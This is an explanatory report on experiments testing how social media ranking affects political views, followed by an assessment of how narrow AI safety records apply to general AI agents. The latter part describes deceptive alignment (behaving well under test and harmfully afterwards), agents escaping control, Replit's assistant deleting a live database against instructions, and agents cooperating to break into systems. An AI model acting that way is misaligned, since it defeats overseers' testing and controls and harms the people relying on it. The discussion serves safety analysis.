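The November finding is the closest to the problem Facebook had in 2018. The Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). They also found that TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards.

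None of these findings is final, and the companies can contest them. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A fine can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be about $11 billion if TikTok's owner, ByteDance, took in the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real screen-time breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented", but considers the legal basis contestable. A regulator can easily check whether autoplay is off, but will find it much harder to check the recommendations, because Meta would have to rank posts by something other than engagement, and the Twitter study suggests that even ranking by users' stated preferences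 has side effects.

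## Experiments on X and Meta: do ranked feeds change what people think?

Experiments show that ranking strongly affects what people see and how long they stay. Its measured effects on political opinions are much smaller, and several large experiments found none. These results matter because the EU, in objecting to TikTok's "rabbit holes", and many critics of Facebook's ranking assume that a feed can change the people who read it.

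### Why viewing records prove little

A man who watches forty far-right videos a week may have picked up his views from them, or he may have looked for them because he already held those views. His viewing record looks the same either way. Ranking makes the two explanations harder to separate, because the software predicts what he will watch from what he has watched before.

A field experiment avoids this problem by assigning feeds at random. Large random groups will be nearly alike in age, politics and other traits, including those nobody measured. If their opinions later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the likely cause.

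Several studies of YouTube have instead used automated accounts, whose viewing the researchers control. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, trained 100,000 such accounts, each on 100 videos of one political leaning, and recorded what YouTube then recommended. The recommendations matched the accounts' leanings and became more radical as the accounts followed the recommendations, especially for right-leaning accounts.

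Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, most of them viewers of far-right videos, and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from each history. One bot then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate news, far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they lingered on the homepage.

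Haroon and colleagues checked whether partisan accounts received partisan recommendations, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues checked whether the recommendations were more partisan than what the same person went on to watch. YouTube could offer a right-wing viewer right-wing videos that are milder than the ones he would pick himself.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues' comparison is better for judging what the recommendations add, and people's actual viewing histories are more realistic than 100 partisan videos watched for 30 seconds each. But those histories probably included many videos that YouTube had recommended, so the method can't fully separate a viewer's taste from the influence of earlier recommendations. Both studies used bots, which have no opinions to change, so neither shows whether anyone became more extreme.

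### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta's researchers and a group of academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had consented. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). One experiment covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months around the presidential election. The researchers gave a random group a chronological feed and left the rest with the usual ranked one.

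People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms, based on figures in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. They also saw different posts:

| Content | Chronological feed compared with ranked feed, Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +15.2% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | +22.1% |
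| Uncivil | −43% | No decrease |

The changes in untrustworthy and uncivil content look large, but each kind made up only about 3% of an average Facebook feed.

By the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, in how far apart they stood on issues, or in *affective polarisation* (liking one's own party's supporters and disliking the other's). The experiment was large enough to detect an average change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so it would very probably have detected a much larger one.

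Two related experiments on Facebook also left polarisation unchanged. In one, removing reshared posts cut political news in people's feeds by more than half. It also made people less well informed, because reshares include more news from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones. The other experiment reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, which normally supply about half of the median user's feed.

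Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that there was "little evidence" that key features of the company's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academics, were more cautious and said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. The experiment may have been too short, the platforms had already existed for a long time, and people also get information elsewhere.

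### The emergency ranking measures

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims of voter fraud, so these experiments did not test its usual ranked feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The experiment may therefore have made ranking look better at filtering out such sources than it normally was.

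By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could explain nearly half of the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds. If the chronological feed contained 68.8% more than the ranked feed, the ranked feed contained about 41% less than the chronological one. Without a 24% cut from the emergency measures, the ranked feed would have contained about 22% less. This assumes that the measures applied throughout the experiment, which they did not. Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that Facebook withdrew several of them by early December and reinstated them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently.

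The original researchers replied that their conclusions stood and that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They had already warned in their paper that a different ranking might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

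The reply is a fair defence of the experiment, but it also limits what we can conclude from it. Finding no change in attitudes after people left an unusually cautious feed doesn't show that Facebook's normal feed had no effect on them.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

Meta's experiment took ranking away from people who already had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both directions on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid 4,965 active American users to stick to a randomly assigned feed, ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment produced four groups:

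| View or behaviour at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

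Turning ranking on raised the figures in the first three rows by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points, calculated before rounding. Turning it off did not significantly change any of them. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

When a study includes many questions, some differences will appear by chance. To guard against this, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Turning ranking on moved that index 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative views. If ranking had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in 1,000.

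Gauthier and colleagues' explanation starts with what the ranked feed promoted. It contained 27% more posts by political activists than the chronological feed, and 58% fewer by news organisations. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in it, and liberal posts only 3%. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts then also appear in a chronological feed. The researchers checked this in the chronological feeds of a smaller group of participants. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the feeds of people who had switched to ranking than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

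If people keep following those accounts, turning ranking off won't undo its effect. The table fits this explanation, since the three groups that had used ranking gave similar answers, whether or not they still had it. But the participants had chosen their own starting feeds, and those who began with the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the difference between turning ranking on and turning it off, but unmeasured traits could still explain it. Also, the rightward shift occurred among the minority who had avoided ranking, so ranking may not affect a typical new X user the same way.

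Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to be sure. The researchers also had to take most participants' word that they had kept to their assigned feed.

The direction of the shift may be specific to X in the United States in 2023. Computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), points out that the ranking promoted posts that drew a strong response, and that these happened to be more conservative. The same kind of ranking could push people to the left elsewhere.

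### Reordering feeds with a browser extension

Researchers can also test rankings that no platform offers. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that rearranged X's ranked feed as it loaded. The study involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published it in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four.

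Participants saw their normal feed for three days. The extension then moved flagged posts far down the page for some of them and added more flagged posts for others. Each group had its own control group. A week later, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each result was barely statistically significant, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two effects went in opposite directions. Seeing fewer flagged posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment showed no lasting change in their emotions.

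Gauthier and colleagues found no change in feelings about the parties when they switched X's own ranking on or off. This is consistent with the findings of Piccardi and colleagues, who removed about 90% of one kind of post. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and the effects could partly cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the switch reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones. The extension experiment shows that hostile political posts can make people like the other party less, but not how much of Americans' mutual dislike comes from X's ranking.

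*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest and broadest of these experiments, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible outlets with a range of political views.

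Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. The experiment gives little support to the idea that making a feed less divisive must greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform.

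But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

### Why the results differ and what they miss

Some of the disagreement comes from calling an effect "detectable" or "not detectable" without saying how large it is. The reduction of 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found is slightly smaller than the smallest change Meta's experiment was designed to detect. An effect of that size could therefore have occurred in both experiments but counted as a finding in only one.

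The starting point may also matter. If ranking has its main effect early on, by changing whom people follow, Meta's experiment came years too late to detect it. This explanation is plausible but not established, because nobody has run the equivalent of X's "on" test on Facebook. The feeds also differed. Facebook's ranking in late 2020 was temporarily suppressing untrustworthy news, while X's ranking in 2023 favoured activists over news organisations.

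The experiments also measured different attitudes. Feelings about the parties tend to be stable, while views on a recent criminal investigation or a distant war are easier to change. Gauthier and colleagues found effects only on the more changeable kind.

A larger limitation of all the experiments on people is that they changed the feeds of individuals and left everyone else's alone. After Facebook's 2018 ranking change, publishers and political parties made more divisive posts because those posts spread further. An experiment that changed a few thousand feeds would miss most of that effect, because people in both groups would see posts written for the new ranking. It would also miss what happens when a user's friends become angrier or calmer. For these reasons, and because their extension could not change feeds on phones, Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better if a whole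 platform adopted them, which is reasonable but untested.

The effects across society could therefore be much larger than the experiments suggest, but feeds can explain only so much. According to Stray and colleagues, affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, and social media did not exist for much of that time. To measure the wider effects, a platform could assign different rankings to whole regions instead of individuals, so that friends, local politicians and local news outlets all had the same ranking. Outside researchers can't run that experiment with a browser extension.

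## Whether this record carries over to more capable AI

The safety record of narrow AI is only indirect evidence about more capable AI, because more capable AI is not built for one defined task. Some people expect it to become safer as its use grows, as flying and card payments have. They mostly mean large language models, which can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject, and AI agents, which use these models to carry out multi-step tasks by browsing the web, running programs or changing records.

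### The hopeful argument

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy, and they expect people to have time to learn how to control AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies adopt AI slowly in dangerous work because they can't foresee everything a complex model might do, and because regulators often demand evidence first. A system has to perform well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with critical ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before it controlled anything important. When automation does cause harm, regulators add new limits, as they did with circuit breakers after the Flash Crash.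 Carelessness also costs companies money. Among self-driving car firms, Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions, and *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because they think that person would soon start approving decisions without checking them.

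Much of the record suggests that automated systems can be made safer without perfect programs, so AI may not have to be perfect either. Boeing made MCAS far safer by adding a second sensor and limiting the system's authority. A cap on orders would have limited the damage from Knight Capital's faulty router, whatever the fault was. Airlines removed the A320's suspect software within days, before anyone had established why it failed.

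Will Hunt reached a similar conclusion about aviation in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), which drew on industry interviews. According to Abhishek Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), companies were using AI first for maintenance forecasts, route planning and advice to staff, and were waiting for standards before using it in flight control. Hunt found little evidence that competition would lead companies to compromise safety, partly because one company's mistakes make passengers nervous about the whole industry. The 737 MAX counts somewhat against this finding, since Boeing was hurrying to compete with Airbus, but Boeing's losses also show how severe the consequences of a failure are in this industry.

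Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a counterexample to their own optimism. Harms were hard to trace to a particular feed, competition pushed companies towards more recommendations, and regulators acted slowly. Both also accept that they could be wrong if AI sets off an unusually strong race between companies, if one company becomes so large that its mistakes affect everyone, or if an agent escapes control and copies itself.

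They name five industries in which companies cut corners on safety until regulation stopped them: clothing, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. A formula in a paper by two specialists in software reliability gives a rough idea of how much five successes are worth. If a method has worked in all n past cases and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the expected chance that it will work next time at

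(n + 1) / (n + 2)

For n = 5 this is 6/7, or 86%. Counting social media as a failure lowers it to 75%. Those odds are good for most purposes but poor if failure would be catastrophic. The formula also assumes that AI belongs in the same group as steamboats and mines, which critics dispute. The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies.

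### What testing can and cannot show

The hopeful argument relies on tests to show when a system is ready for more responsibility. Testing works well when people can tolerate an occasional failure, but it becomes impractical when they can't.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) treats a program's failures as random events because the inputs that expose its bugs arrive unpredictably. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt).

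Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion hours, the limit for a catastrophic failure on an airliner. The rule of three still applies, with hours in place of trials:

e^(−t / 1,000,000,000) = 0.05

t = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3,000,000,000 hours

One copy of the system would have to run for about 342,000 years. All the world's large jets together, flying at their 2025 rate, would need 38 years without a failure or a change to the software.

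Testers can divide the hours among many copies of a system. Butler and Finelli thought this would help little because flight computers were so expensive that a test could rarely include more than ten. Copies of an AI agent cost much less, and a million of them could complete three billion hours in about four months. The number of hours may therefore be a smaller obstacle for AI than it was for avionics. But the test conditions have to resemble real use, and somebody has to judge whether each result was right, which can take longer than producing it. If another AI does the judging, its mistakes add to the uncertainty.

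Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction and asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without a failure give even odds of another thousand, but only a 9% chance of another 10,000. Even a billion hours without a failure give only even odds of another billion.

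Finding and fixing faults helps less and less, because the common ones turn up first. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the one it replaced.

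Airliners turned out to be very safe even though they never passed a three-billion-hour test. The statistics show only that testing alone could not have proved this in advance. Besides testing, aviation relies on simple designs, backup systems and small changes to proven equipment. Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten experts on aviation safety and AI for *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, and several credited the industry's record partly to slow change. One said that manufacturers spend five years researching and testing a component, and once it is certified "they don't want to touch it". Millions of flights then provide evidence about the same design.

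The same interviewee feared that AI developers would keep releasing new versions before anyone had assessed how the last one performed in service. Each release would restart the count of hours without an incident.

A good record can also be misleading when a system is used in a new setting. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a model from the medical software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

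Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody can measure how similar two programs are for this purpose. For example, they ask how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system. An autopilot and a language model have much less in common, so the autopilot's accident rate isn't even a rough guide to how often an AI agent will fail. Engineers can still use the methods that made autopilots safe.

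### Perrow's theory and the organisations that avoid accidents

Charles Perrow gave a more pessimistic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises his theory that accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways operators can't follow and are also *tightly coupled*, so trouble in one quickly spreads to others. The interaction can then cause an accident even if no single failure would have.

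The Flash Crash fits this description well, since most of the trading programs involved apparently worked as intended. Safety devices can add new interactions, as the trading pauses of 24 August 2015 did. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion.

Perrow also thought that organisations faced a dilemma, because they can't fully centralise control and also let local staff decide. Central control makes a system simpler but couples its parts more tightly, while local control loosens the coupling but makes the system more complex.

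Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations* reply that some, such as air traffic control centres, seem to handle dangerous work for long periods without a major accident. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, such organisations set goals and safety rules centrally but let trained staff make decisions on the spot. They also keep backups, rehearse in simulators and allow only limited learning by trial and error.

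Both theories have weaknesses as guides to AI. Perrow's predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, and a system that fails once in 10,000 years may be safe enough. Researchers who study reliable organisations start with those that have avoided disaster and look for what they have in common, so their work can't easily show which habits prevented disaster or whether some of the organisations were lucky.

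Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy describe, try to reconcile the two theories by looking at change over time. A careful organisation can control a dangerous system for years, but its good record encourages shortcuts, and staff drift away from the written procedures. An emergency then demands close coordination that they can no longer provide. Citigroup loosened a trading control in March 2020 and then left it unreviewed, which shows how such drift can begin.

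*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI companies, using the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX as examples. It warns that an organisation can follow all its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. Knight Capital, too, had reviewed and certified its controls before its trading failure.

Others hope to copy the habits of reliable organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes public audits and deliberate attempts to break AI systems, in the spirit of organisations preoccupied with failure. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) would apply similar principles to managing the agents themselves. But air traffic controllers have had years of practice in a stable system, and AI developers would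 have to build the same habits while the technology keeps changing.

### Does general AI fail in a different way?

Roman Yampolskiy believes narrow AI is a poor comparison for superintelligent systems, those far more capable than people, because a single failure of such a system might cause a catastrophe "without a chance for recovery". In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2018) treats failures of narrow AI as moderately serious, like those in cybersecurity. The aviation industry learned much of what it knows by investigating crashes and then repairing the aircraft that were still flying, which wouldn't work for a system whose first failure left nobody able to recover.

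Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions and causes a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, as more observations did for an asteroid that had appeared to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. That possibility is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

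Their stronger reply is that an AI would have to behave well in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones. This is a good reply if the worry is an AI that misunderstands its instructions, because the misunderstanding would show up early. It is weaker if the worry is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during tests and harmfully once it has more power. If a system can tell a test from real use, even three billion hours of testing without a failure might be no evidence of how it will act in real use.

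Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Testers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to catch deception, and protect the computers and infrastructure that a harmful AI would need. These are real advantages, and card fraud investigators lack the first of them. But nobody has shown that these measures would be enough against a system more capable than its testers.

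Yampolskiy's claim also depends on how much the system can do. In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy wrote that the AI of that time could do harm only through the power people put directly in its control. A general-purpose model that can only draft letters for a person to check can't cause an irreversible disaster by itself. Restricting what a system can do is therefore useful whether or not Yampolskiy is right about superintelligence, provided the restrictions hold.

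### Which conditions hold for AI agents in 2026

A narrow system's safety record is a better guide to another system's safety if both change slowly and have a bounded task, a limited set of actions, independent checks, and faults that don't adapt to those checks.

| Condition | Airliner autopilot | Card-fraud model | General-purpose AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Yes | Yes | Only if the operator narrows it |
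| Limited actions | Yes | Yes | Depends on its access and on whether the limits hold |
| Slow change | Yes | Partly, because banks retrain it | No |
| Independent checks | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Faults that don't adapt to checks | Yes | No, because criminals do | Uncertain |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how reliably agents work. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks that required web browsing and work with files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The agents attempted each task five times, and the researchers also reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail.

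The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. An agent that could do a task often failed when it tried the same task again, whereas an autopilot's software is repeatable. An agent with a 90% success rate has only a 59% chance of getting the same task right five times in a row, if each attempt is independent. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some did worse when the same request was worded differently.

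Other results were more encouraging. The newest models predicted their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer of the airline's rules. Serious violations were rare, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. But each agent had only 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. Even if an agent had broken no rules in those runs, its true violation rate could have been as high as 2.3%, which would mean thousands of violations in a few hundred thousand customer requests.

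Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge rule violations, and they tested ordinary faults but not deliberate attacks. Models released since then may do better. Reliability improved more on the airline tasks than on the open-ended research tasks, and the researchers suggest this may be partly because the airline tasks are more tightly structured. If so, a narrower task would make an agent more dependable as well as easier to test.

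Limits on an agent's actions are only useful if the agent can't ignore them. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Such instructions are like the warnings that Citigroup's trader clicked away, while denying the agent access to the database would be like a hard block. Even technical barriers can fail. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, reported on OpenAI agents that had cooperated to break into another company's systems during a security test.

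A system can work acceptably without meeting every condition, as card-fraud models do. Criminals constantly adapt to them, but each mistake is usually small and the bank can refund the customer. An AI agent whose mistakes are also small and easy to correct doesn't need an airliner's safety record. A programmer who reviews an agent's code before using it can tolerate one failure in ten, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that the same agent could be unacceptable if it worked alone.

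The record of narrow AI therefore reasonably supports using agents that have restricted access and whose mistakes people can notice and undo. It gives little support for letting an agent with broad access act without review, because such an agent would be less stable than an autopilot, and its errors would be more harmful and harder to notice than a fraud model's.

### Which safety practices AI companies have adopted

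The aviation practice most useful to AI companies may be sharing information about failures. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins, who studies air safety, describes a group that American airlines, unions and government agencies formed in 1997. Its members agreed that airlines would not compete on safety, and the group now looks for signs of danger in data from ordinary flights. He finds that AI companies mostly work on safety separately and react after something goes wrong. He suggests that every AI product have a button for reporting dangerous answers to both the company and a shared safety organisation.

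AI has incident databases, built largely from news reports, but otherwise only parts of such a system. A California law that took effect in January 2026, SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. This is closer to mandatory accident reporting than to aviation's confidential reports of near misses, and the only public reporting the law requires is anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. In 2026, Rabanser and colleagues were still recommending a culture of reporting incidents and investigating them afterwards.

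A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one forces a developer to state its assumptions, and might have exposed Boeing's belief that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure within seconds. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. But the company decides whether its own argument is good enough, and the findings of Barkett and colleagues suggest that completing the paperwork can give false comfort. One expert interviewed by Hayes and Skogstad questioned whether it makes sense to certify a system in advance if its behaviour is designed to evolve.

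Companies have gone further with staged release, giving a few users a system before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so they could secure their software first, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The programme was called Project Glasswing. In June the company released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

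In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They note that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology, which happens slowly. The hopeful argument is therefore incomplete, because slow adoption gives people time to prevent accidents but may not give them time to prepare for misuse. *Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones, so delaying a release gives defenders months at most. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to use that time to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids against attack.

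The US government has also begun to examine some models before release, which could provide the independent check that most AI systems lack. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement. Other companies can't learn from secret evaluations the way airlines learn from published accident reports.

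A developer can easily provide a kill switch for a model that runs on its own computers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, Lawfare reports. The withdrawal showed that a company can take a widely used model out of service, though the government's aim was not to stop a malfunction. Stopping an agent in the middle of a harmful task is harder. As Knight Capital's failure showed, a company needs an automatic trigger, or an employee who has the authority to act before anyone knows the cause. Neither helps with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Regulators could trace the A320s that had the suspect software, but nobody has a list of all the copies of an open-weight model.
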